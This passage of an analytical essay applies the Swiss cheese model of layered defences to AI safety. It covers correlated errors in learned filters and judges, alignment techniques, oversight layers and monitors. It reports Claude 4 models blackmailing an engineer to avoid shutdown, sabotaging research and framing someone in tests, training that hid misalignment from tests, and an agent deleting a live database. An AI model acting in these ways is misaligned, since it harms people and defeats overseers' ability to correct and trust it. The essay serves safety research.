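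Finally, some layers provide much more protection than others for the same money or effort. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it may have been better to spend more on testing and approving vaccines quickly than to add one more precaution of modest benefit. A research group with one employee will probably achieve more by working on one layer than by dividing that person's time among five.

Defenders of layering have good replies to some of these objections. A layer usually gets harder to improve as it gets better, so further effort may accomplish more elsewhere. Nobody can be certain that a layer is as good as it looks, and a second layer offers some protection if it isn't. In safety engineering, a second barrier is also meant to supplement a good first one, not to excuse building the first one badly. That principle is sound, but it doesn't help a company that can't afford both.

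They also point out that a layer that doesn't stop an attack can still slow the attacker down, use up their money and effort, or alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt to get past a set of safeguards has a 5 percent chance of success. An attacker who can make 20 attempts will succeed about 64 percent of the time. If the company notices the blocked attempts and shuts the attacker out after five, the figure falls to about 23 percent. This improvement comes entirely from the company's response to the warning, since each attempt is still as likely to succeed as before.

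This reply is strongest when attacks take time and someone is watching, because a delay helps little if nobody uses it to respond. It is weaker if the attacker can open new accounts freely or practice on a stolen copy of the model, and it fails if the first successful attack does irreversible harm. The value of a weak layer therefore depends partly on how quickly people respond to attacks, which a miss rate doesn't measure.

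### Four ways for humanity to survive

Three philosophers have applied the picture on a much larger scale. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, used a Swiss cheese model to estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity, which for them includes a drastic and lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. They considered a period of a few thousand years. Their four layers are ways in which humanity might survive:

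- technical plateau, in which scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans research that would make it so powerful;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. These layers are slices in a looser sense than Reason's. For example, nobody builds or maintains a technical plateau, so it would be a lucky fact about science rather than a safeguard.

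Cappelen and colleagues multiplied four chances: that technical plateau fails, that a ban fails if there is no technical plateau, that alignment fails if there is neither a technical plateau nor a ban, and that oversight fails if everything else has. This is the general rule with conditional miss rates, which is correct whether or not the layers are independent.

The results vary enormously with the starting numbers. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 percent. With a 90 percent chance for each layer it is one in ten thousand, and with a 10 percent chance it is about 66 percent. Someone who puts most faith in alignment might give the four layers chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent, in the order of the list, which makes destruction 21.6 percent likely. For a pessimist who gives every layer a chance somewhere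 between 5 and 25 percent, the range runs from about 32 to 81 percent. (The paper puts the lower end at roughly 24 percent, which appears to be an arithmetical slip.)

Cappelen and colleagues concluded that the risk is probably at least 5 percent, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence in particular layers. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk at or below 5 percent, alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75 percent chance of saving humanity if the plateaus fail. This calculation is useful for getting optimists to say what they are relying on. Whether their confidence is misplaced depends on the paper's separate arguments against each layer.

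The hardest part of using the correct formula is estimating the probabilities. The formula requires the chance that oversight works in a world where AI has become extremely powerful, no ban has held and alignment has failed. It is easy to estimate how likely oversight is to work in general instead, and write down 50 percent. But those earlier failures would suggest that humanity was in a difficult situation, just as a request that gets past one filter is probably hard to catch.

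By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, multiplying the layers' failure rates can greatly understate the risk. Suppose four layers each have a 20 percent chance of failing in a favorable world and an 80 percent chance in an unfavorable one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each layer then has a 50 percent chance of failing overall. Multiplying those four figures gives a 6.25 percent chance of destruction, but the correct figure is about 21 percent.

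The pressure to build more capable AI is a common cause that threatens the ban, alignment and oversight. This gives some reason to doubt Cappelen and colleagues' claim that the challenges to each layer are structurally independent of the challenges to the others. They themselves expect a race between developers to make a ban difficult. They also expect developers to keep building new systems if the existing ones turn out to be harmless but unhelpful, and to keep making safe systems more powerful until they may no longer be safe.

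The layers can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want more work on turning accidents and near misses into support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should allow accidents. Suppose better oversight lowered its own chance of failing from 50 to 40 percent but, by preventing accidents that might have led to a ban, raised the ban's chance of failing from 50 to 65 percent. The chance that both fail would rise from 25 to 26 percent.

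## What does the picture hide when the layers are learned models?

A drawing of separate slices doesn't show where each slice came from. Several layers around a chatbot are usually learned models, and a developer may have trained them from the same base model, on the same examples and with the same method. They can then have holes in the same places from the start, and changing one layer can move the holes in another.

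### What the slices have in common

Suppose a company builds a chatbot, an input filter and an output filter from one base model. If that model was trained on very little Telugu, a language of southern India, all three will probably handle Telugu badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a similar example, in which neither filter can interpret Telugu written in another alphabet. Multiplying the two filters' miss rates in English would therefore give a misleading estimate of how well they protect users in India.

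The layers can also share training data. If the company uses one collection of harmful requests for refusal training and for both filters, a kind of request missing from the collection is missing from the training of all three layers. They can share labels too, which mark which training examples are harmful. If the same team, or the same AI model, labels the examples for every layer, each layer may learn the same mistakes. And if the company trains every layer by the same method, the layers may all do badly on requests unlike any of the examples.

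Reason would have called these choices latent conditions, because people make them long before a harmful request arrives. A diagram of the finished safeguards leaves them out.

Even layers that work in different ways can depend on the same thing. For instance, some filters read the chatbot's internal activity instead of its words, so they may fail when the chatbot misunderstands a request. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around the same model and found that they didn't fail independently, though the experiment couldn't determine whether the safeguards' designs were the cause.

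### How a change to one layer affects another

Changing one learned layer can affect the others, particularly when they are successive stages in the training of one model. In a nuclear plant, by contrast, replacing a pump normally doesn't affect the alarms.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage added between a model's base training and its alignment training. This stage trains the model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, a statement of how it should behave. Two models given identical alignment training afterward could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents had discussed. In the Swiss cheese picture, the alignment training would be the same slice both times, but with holes in different places. A company that changes the earlier stage therefore has to retest the later one, even if the later one hasn't changed.

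Monitors can also become less useful without anyone changing them. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads the chain of thought then has less information to use, as OpenAI found with Astra. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to develop monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly. Such monitors might catch things the model never writes down, but they are tied even more closely to one particular network, and retraining it could change what their readings mean.

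### Learned filters and fixed rules

Some safeguards are fixed rules rather than learned models. For example, a company can block an AI agent's account from deleting records in a certain database. The database checks the account's permissions every time the agent tries, so the wording of a request makes no difference. A learned filter instead estimates whether a request is harmful, based on its training examples, and it can be wrong about a new request.

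In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Nathalie Baracaldo describes access rules as "hard" enforcement because they give the same result every time and often come with guarantees. Learned filters are "soft" because they work only with some probability. An even weaker method, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, is to write the rule into the model's instructions and hope that the model follows it. An access rule could have stopped a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

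Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement wherever people can state a policy precisely enough. A simple pattern search can find Social Security numbers, and a list can block forbidden words. But nobody can write an exact rule for hate speech, or for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Baracaldo accepts that a company has to use a learned model or something similar for those. Sometimes it makes sense to use both kinds of enforcement, such as a list of forbidden words together with a filter trained to recognize hateful speech.

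Fixed rules have holes too. An administrator may grant too many permissions, forget to cancel those of an employee who has left, or not know about a tool that offers another way into the database. But these holes don't come from a base model, so there is less reason to expect them to line up with the holes in a learned filter. A fixed rule is therefore worth combining with a learned filter, even if the two have similar miss rates on their own.

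However, you can't always tell from a slice's label which kind it is. Baracaldo describes a system called Conseca, in which a language model writes an access policy for each situation and ordinary software enforces it. Even if the software applies the policy perfectly, the policy may be wrong. A diagram would show this slice as access control, although some of its holes come from the language model. Similarly, a guardrail in the Data61 architecture can be a fixed rule or a learned model.

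### Counting donuts

Baracaldo compares a language model to a donut whose hole stands for the model's random errors, its unreliable obedience to instructions and its vulnerability to manipulation. Further training adds sprinkles and may shrink the hole. Baracaldo recommends always choosing the model with this training, but counts it as only one slice of the cheese.

By this count, a chatbot with refusal training, careful instructions and further safety training has one layer of protection, though a company might list three. Baracaldo also advises against using a model to guard itself. A disguised request that misleads the model when it writes an answer may well mislead it again when it checks that answer.

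This is good advice, though self-checking isn't useless. Language models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a second look may catch a random slip, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake the model makes consistently. A company could find out which kind of mistake its model makes by giving it the same harmful requests many times and seeing whether it fails on the same ones.

The donut rule may also be too strict about training. Filtering the training data and refusal training both act on the same model, but they should fail for partly different reasons, so together they can protect better than either alone. They would still fail together if someone stole the model and retrained it on the filtered-out material.

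The rule also doesn't cover two models that are different but related, such as a chatbot and a filter made from the same base model. Together they provide more protection than one layer but may provide less than two independent layers, and a company would have to measure how much less.

### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to get the filter from another company. How much this helps depends on how differently the two companies' models fail. Since 2025, several groups have measured how differently models fail, mostly with exam questions and grading tasks.

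*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a public leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random picks.

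Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Buying models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

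Picking at random is a low standard for comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer the questions of ten benchmarks five times each, giving 703 pairs to compare. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, then scored the pair's shared failures from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (the maximum).

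They also tried to predict which pairs would fail together by running the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts through a compression program. If the program can shorten two answers much more together than separately, the answers have patterns in common. After they corrected for how often each character appears, the most similar pairs had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, and the most different pairs 0.086. Comparing the meaning of the answers was no use on its own, since the most similar pairs scored 0.141 and the most different 0.139.

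Choosing a different enough model may therefore cut shared failures by about half, but even the most different pairs still failed together more often than they would by chance. The study compared existing models and did not test whether changing a model would change its failures.

A harmful request gets through a row of filters when all of them miss it. Agreement on a wrong answer is slightly different, because two models can fail the same exam question by giving different answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) took a measure of how far two models fail on the same questions and refined it to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

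They also had nine models grade other models' written answers without access to the correct ones. The graders favored models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent against 41. An output filter with the same misconception as the chatbot would likewise accept the chatbot's mistake as a good answer.

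Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly the errors of ten AI judges were correlated. The average correlation between two judges was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This fits a standard formula for a panel of n judges with an average correlation r:

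number of independent judges they are worth = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.21, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. The more accurate judges made more closely related errors, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel that did even worse. Its nine judges, from seven model families, judged how one sentence relates to another, on items that 100 people had also labeled. They were equivalent to between 2 and 2.5 independent judges, and the panel was no real improvement on its best member.

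Even a correlation of 0.21 matters a lot when failures are rare. If two filters each missed 10 percent of harmful requests and their misses had that correlation, together they would miss 2.9 percent. That is much better than one filter alone, but almost three times the 1 percent that independent filters would miss. The judges were not screening dangerous requests, so the correlation between two real filters could be higher or lower.

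Panels of judges also combine their decisions differently from a row of safeguards. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Voting fails in this case because models that share a mistake can outvote the ones that are right.

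A row of filters needs only one filter to catch an error, not a majority, so the more relevant figure is how often all 15 models were wrong. That happened on 1.6 percent of the questions, compared with 9.5 percent for the best model alone. The other 14 models therefore helped, but far less than independent ones would have. If each of the 14 had been right only half the time, independently of one another and of the best model, all 15 would have been wrong on fewer than one question in 100,000.

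### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Researchers can measure shared errors only in models that exist. For techniques that are meant to keep much more capable systems safe, they have to reason about how each one might fail. Dung and Mai did this for seven ways of building or training a safe AI system:

- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback): people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
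- RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback): another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that it will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
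- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and training then builds their combined ability into a new system.

They compared these techniques under seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- Cost: developers can't or won't accept the expense or loss of performance.
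- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models start to pretend that they are aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Spreading: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it.
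- Generalization: what a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

"Fails" in the table means that the condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spreading | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
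| RLAIF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

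Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning, without running experiments. They argue, for example, that RLHF is not vulnerable to collusion because the ratings come directly from people, so the model has no second AI system to collude with. They also argue that debate fails if AI becomes capable enough, because at some point a human judge could no longer follow the arguments.

If a developer stacked RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, all three layers would fail under five of the seven conditions. The stack covers only the other two, cost and collusion, and only RLHF covers collusion. These techniques are easy to combine because each one adjusts a model that already has most of its abilities. Dung and Mai trace many of their shared weaknesses to that same feature, so the most convenient stack is also one of the least diverse in how its layers fail.

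Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair in theory, since generalization is the only condition under which both clearly fail. Dung and Mai want more research on combining them. However, they knew of no leading model trained with debate, and the method's cost is uncertain. If a company dropped debate to save money, it would lose its protection against deception, because representation engineering doesn't protect against it. Cost therefore differs from the other six conditions, because a cheap second layer doesn't make up for one that goes unused because it is expensive.

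One pair in the table, representation engineering and Scientist AI, covers every condition, although Dung and Mai don't single it out. But Scientist AI is only a proposal, its cost is a serious obstacle, and nobody knows whether the two would work together.

The table doesn't always match the text. Dung and Mai released a preprint in October 2025, and the version they presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI has the same three contradictions:

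- The table clears iterated amplification of deception and collusion, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both.
- The table marks Scientist AI as unclear on capability, but the text calls this a condition under which it fails.
- The table marks representation engineering as failing on generalization, but the discussion leaves this out when it compares the technique with debate.

The contradiction about iterated amplification matters most. If the text is right, the technique fails under four conditions instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses, where Dung and Mai put it. The table is probably right about representation engineering, because the detailed analysis lists dangerous generalization as a key weakness. None of this affects the result for the three convenient techniques.

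Counting the marks gives only a rough idea of the danger. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail on different occasions. Some conditions may be much more likely than others, and several may occur together, for instance if a sudden jump in ability makes deception easier. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They left out monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance controls, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently. The table is most useful for identifying doubtful combinations that researchers could then test.

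### Safety training that stays narrow

Dangerous generalization affects all of the seven techniques except Scientist AI. Anthropic's 2026 research gives some idea of how serious the problem is today.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the models worked on their own with tools such as email.

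The obvious repair was to train the model on scenarios similar to the tests. About 10,000 examples of good behavior reduced the rate of misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on the test scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues called such repairs risky because "they reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general." The training had weakened another layer, the test, because the model now did well on it but still misbehaved elsewhere.

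Kutasov and colleagues also found a hole that two learned models shared. They selected training examples with a preference model, which Anthropic used to score answers during training. This worked even worse than choosing the examples in which Claude had avoided the bad action. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of how to behave in these situations, and a scoring model can't correct a mistake that it also makes.

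Other kinds of training carried over much better. One set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, looks quite different from the tests. Training on it still produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in an automated audit. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

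So narrow generalization isn't inevitable, and how well a model generalizes depends heavily on the quality of the training examples. But that quality depended partly on Claude, which drafted the advice examples and then rewrote the answers to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. If Claude misinterpreted part of the constitution, the rewritten answers could train the same error into the next model.

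Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training still often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had reported progress on this problem in May.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

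These ten failures all have public tests, so the agents could check their progress. The results suggest that a repair can generalize well when people know what they are trying to repair. They offer less reassurance about failures that nobody has described yet, which are the most likely to pass through several layers unnoticed.

### A layer that doesn't get tired

An AI model may make mistakes similar to another model's but different from a tired person's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) made this case in response to a benchmark for laboratory safety. The benchmark's creators had concluded that current models were not safe enough for laboratories because none could identify more than 70 percent of hazards. Radpour objected that this treats the model as if it worked alone. If it checks a researcher's work, it only has to notice some of the hazards the researcher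 misses to be useful.

People miss hazards when they are exhausted, too focused on one task to notice anything else, or used to a risk after months without an accident. A language model has none of these problems. Radpour added an AI layer to a version of Reason's figure and argued that the layer is valuable because its errors are "entirely distinct from human error modes".

To show the possible benefit, Radpour calculated that a researcher who notices 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70 percent would together miss 6 percent. If the researcher is on a night shift and notices only half, the two together would miss 15 percent. These figures come from multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes that the researcher and the assistant miss hazards independently, as the argument is supposed to establish.

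Radpour also cited results from medicine. In one study, AI support reduced doctors' diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent, and other work in emergency medicine reported 37 percent fewer misdiagnoses. This is better evidence because it concerns people working with AI. But more than half of the errors remained in the first study, whereas in Radpour's calculation an assistant that notices 70 percent of hazards leaves only 30 percent of the researcher's misses. The comparison is rough, since diagnosing a patient differs from spotting a hazard. The doctors may have ignored good advice, or the AI may have done poorly on the same cases. Neither result directly shows how much human and AI errors overlap.

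The researcher and the assistant probably overlook some of the same hazards, because language models learn largely from what people have written. If safety manuals neglect a hazard, both may miss it. Still, the assistant can be useful without being independent, and Radpour is right that a score below 70 percent doesn't show whether a laboratory would be safer with it.

Radpour recognizes that the most dangerous errors occur when people accept an AI's wrong answer without question. In the survey that accompanied the benchmark, more than 30 percent of researchers had moderate or high trust in the models' suggestions. Radpour sees this partly as a sensible response to human fallibility, but that trust could also undo the benefit of having an assistant. If the researcher who notices 80 percent of hazards stops looking and relies on the assistant that notices 70 percent, the laboratory would miss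 30 percent of its hazards, compared with 20 percent if it had no assistant.

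## Did the criticisms from safety science reach AI?

Only some of the criticisms reached AI. Safety scientists have argued about Reason's Swiss cheese model for more than twenty years. They have objected that it is linear, static and vague, that it explains accidents best in hindsight, and that it misses accidents in which every part works as designed. Writers on AI have mostly taken up another objection, that layers which look separate may fail together. The others come up in only a few places in writing on AI, and some of them are weaker than they first appear.

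### Dominoes and cheese

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher and perhaps the best-known critic, sorted accident models into three groups in 2004. In a simple linear model, one event leads to the next, and people prevent the accident by removing an event. In a complex linear model, unsafe acts combine with latent conditions, and people prevent the accident by strengthening the defenses. In a systemic model, causes and effects act on one another. Hollnagel put the Swiss cheese model in the complex linear group, as Larouzee and Le Coze recount, and considered the systemic models an advance on it.

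Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who had run the 1986 experiment with 27 programs, was harsher. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) called the Swiss cheese model a new drawing of the domino model, which an insurance company employee named Heinrich introduced in 1931. His five dominoes stood for a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Each one knocks over the next. Leveson thought the holes simply replaced the dominoes, since they also come in a fixed order and the accident can't skip one.

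Hopkins (2023) answers this well in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is enough to bring down the last. In Reason's picture, a failure in one barrier does not affect the next, which will normally stop the hazard. Each failure is necessary but not sufficient for the accident. Hopkins wrote the essay for a volume in Reason's honor, so he is hardly neutral, but he is right about the difference. It matters for AI too, because a filter behind a chatbot would be useless if the chatbot's failure to refuse a request also disabled the filter.

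His answer doesn't address feedback, so that part of Hollnagel's objection stands. Suppose a company's output filter works so well that its managers cut back on refusal training. A later layer has then weakened an earlier one, which an arrow running in one direction through a row of slices can't show. Hopkins also hasn't persuaded everyone about the dominoes, since *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) still groups the two models together as chains of events.

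### A mouse at the cheese

Sidney Dekker, another prominent critic, objected that the picture treats an organization as a fixed set of separate parts. Someone who thinks this way may check each part carefully but never examine how the whole works. Safeguard's *pure reason*, an article on Reason's legacy, similarly objects that the picture can't show how safety gradually erodes. It calls the cheese a "static metaphor", although Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices.

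The mouse would be a useful addition to diagrams of AI safeguards. A company might check slightly fewer flagged conversations each month to save money, each cut too small to worry anyone. Reason did write that the holes keep moving, so it's unfair to say he thought of defenses as fixed. But that doesn't explain why they tend to grow when money is short. A 1995 version of his model came closer to explaining this, with two-way arrows for feedback and a distinction between a workplace's changeable climate and its more lasting culture. Larouzee and Le Coze know of nobody who used that version.

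### What counts as a hole?

Several aviation researchers complained that the picture gives investigators no method for finding slices and holes in a real accident. Perneger's survey supports them, since people who knew the model well disagreed about its parts. Perneger also recounts that the safety expert Ronald Westrum told a US government committee in 2000 about a conference where six speakers in a row had shown Swiss cheese diagrams. Westrum took this as a sign that the field had found a common language, but Perneger's results suggest that the speakers and their audience may have meant different things by it.

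Reason replied in 2006 that no experiment could refute the model, but that he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind. Provan and Rae, safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia, rejected this on their podcast as "the worst excuse possible that an academic can give". Larouzee and Le Coze are more forgiving. They think that people from different professions can use a drawing to work together because it leaves room for interpretation.

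Both views are reasonable, because they concern different uses. A loose picture can help an engineer, a lawyer and a manager start discussing what might go wrong. To decide whether a model is safe to release, they also need to agree on what each layer is supposed to stop and how they would know it had failed, and the picture doesn't help them with that.

### The wisdom of hindsight

After an accident, investigators know which weaknesses mattered and can easily conclude that the people involved should have known too. Dekker made this criticism of accident investigation in general. A version of it applies to investigations that use Reason's model, because nearly every organization has latent conditions and a determined search will find some. Reason himself worried in 1997 that investigators might have gone too far in looking for causes remote from the accident. In 2004 Young and colleagues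 warned of a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders", in which investigators might overlook an ordinary human error.

Hopkins replied that hindsight is a bias when people use it to assign blame but an advantage when they use it to prevent the next accident. If an operator misread a dial because the lighting was poor, an investigator looking back can see that the dial needs a lamp. Dekker had also argued that looking back has doubtful value because nobody can predict the future from the past, but the investigator can recommend the lamp without predicting anything.

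The reply works well for investigators but less well for designers, who have no accident to learn from. Hopkins accepts that any accident has endless causes without which it wouldn't have happened, and he advises concentrating on those that someone can control. That still leaves a long list for a developer about to release its first model with a dangerous new ability. Reason believed that inspectors could find latent conditions before an accident, and they often can. But many organizations have rushed schedules and outdated procedures and never have a disaster, so an inspector who finds these conditions still can't tell how close a disaster is.

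### When nothing has failed

The most serious objection for AI is that a system can do harm while each of its parts does what its designers specified. Leveson has made this argument for years, often about software. A program carries out its instructions rather than breaking as a pump can, so a dangerous result must come from a mistake in the requirements or the design. She asks how anyone could build a simple barrier against such a mistake.

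A medical chatbot could give an unsafe answer even when all three of its safeguards work as specified. The first safeguard protects privacy by removing personal details, including age, from each question. The second has the chatbot give standard adult doses when it doesn't know the patient's age. The third blocks any dose that would be dangerous for an adult. If a parent asks about a medicine for a four-year-old, the chatbot gives an adult dose, and the child would be safer without the first safeguard.

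*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine learning model that US health-care providers used to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past treatment to measure how ill the patient was. But much less money is spent on Black patients' care in the US than on that of other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had worried about bias but still overlooked this problem. Even if the model had predicted costs perfectly, it could have given the wrong people priority.

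A defender of the Swiss cheese model could call the choice of cost a latent condition and draw it as a hole. Reason's theory allows this, and the choice does resemble the management decisions he had in mind. But if people can add a hole after any accident, the model will fit every accident, including those nobody would have looked for beforehand. Here the objections about vagueness and hindsight strengthen the one about interactions.

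With learned models, it's even harder to say whether a part has failed. Engineers can compare a pump with its specification, but nobody writes down the right answer to every question a chatbot might receive. A developer's policy covers some questions, and people may disagree about the rest. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a harmful answer came from a hole in the model or from a bad policy that it followed.

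### Did the critics attack a caricature?

The criticisms from safety science partly reached AI. Larouzee and Le Coze argue that the critics concentrated on the simplified figure from 2000 and ignored the versions that show how management decisions weaken defenses. They also point out that Leveson misread the model. She wrote that it presents an operator's unsafe act as the final event, but the final event in the model is the accident.

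Leveson also thinks the model puts too much emphasis on human error. If the wings fell off a plane, she writes, the Swiss cheese model would place major responsibility on the pilot's actions. This criticism doesn't fit Reason's theory. Hopkins points out that Reason's 1997 book includes a path from latent conditions to an accident without any front-line error, and that both space shuttle disasters followed it. The decisive mistakes were management decisions made before launch, and the crews of Challenger and Columbia did nothing unsafe.

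One of Leveson's own examples shows how Reason's theory can help. A Boeing 757 crashed while approaching Cali, Colombia, and the accident report gave four causes, all things the pilots had done or not done. One was that they had failed to go back to basic radio navigation when the automated system became confusing. Leveson reasonably asks why the report didn't treat the confusing automation as the cause. An investigator who had taken Reason's latent conditions seriously would have asked the same question.

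The critics also disagree with one another. Hollnagel called the Swiss cheese model epidemiological, but Leveson insists epidemiological models are quite different. She accuses him of repeatedly attacking straw men, and Hopkins accuses her of doing the same to Reason.

Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that ambition and money played a part in the criticisms, since people who offer a new accident model can build a reputation and sell advice based on it. This may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which arguments are sound, and it applies equally to Reason, who worked part-time until 2012 for a consulting firm he and Wreathall had founded.

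This defense supports Reason's theory better than it supports borrowed versions of his diagram. AI writers usually draw slices, holes and an arrow, much as in the 2000 figure, and leave out the management decisions behind the holes. An objection that doesn't apply to Reason's theory may therefore still apply to a diagram in an AI report. Larouzee and Le Coze also call the model systemic because it includes senior managers. That answers the complaint that the model blames workers, but not the objection that accidents can happen when parts interact badly without failing.

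### Are the holes random?

Kroll and colleagues mention the Swiss cheese model once in their argument about accidents, describing it as an older model "in which failure is assumed to be random". Leveson had similarly criticized the model in 2011 for assuming that barriers are independent and that their holes line up partly at random.

This is mostly wrong as a description of Reason's theory. He became interested in error in the early 1970s, after he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot while making tea with a hungry cat howling at him. He noticed that the mistake wasn't random, because he had been doing two similar things at once. He later compared latent conditions in organizations to germs already present in a body. He proposed that an accident becomes more likely as these conditions accumulate, and that people higher up in an organization can create more of them. If failures were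 purely random, there would be no reason to look for their sources among senior managers.

Perneger, who was sympathetic to the model, also described it as random, so the critics did not invent that version. He explained that the holes "open and close at random" and that harm occurs when they line up by chance. He thought the model rightly drew attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action. This is easy to believe from Reason's 2000 article, because the holes keep opening, closing and moving, and the figure shows no other reason for them to line up.

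Part of the confusion comes from using "random" to mean both "unpredictable" and "independent". The day on which two layers fail together may be unpredictable even if the failures have a common cause. Suppose an AI company has two teams that check alerts about misuse. In an ordinary week, each team misses 5 percent of the serious alerts. One week in ten, the company launches a product, the teams are short of staff, and each misses 50 percent. Each team then misses 9.5 percent overall. If their misses were independent overall, both teams would miss about 0.9 percent of the same alerts. If their misses are independent only within each week, both miss about 2.7 percent, and more than nine-tenths of those shared misses occur in launch weeks.

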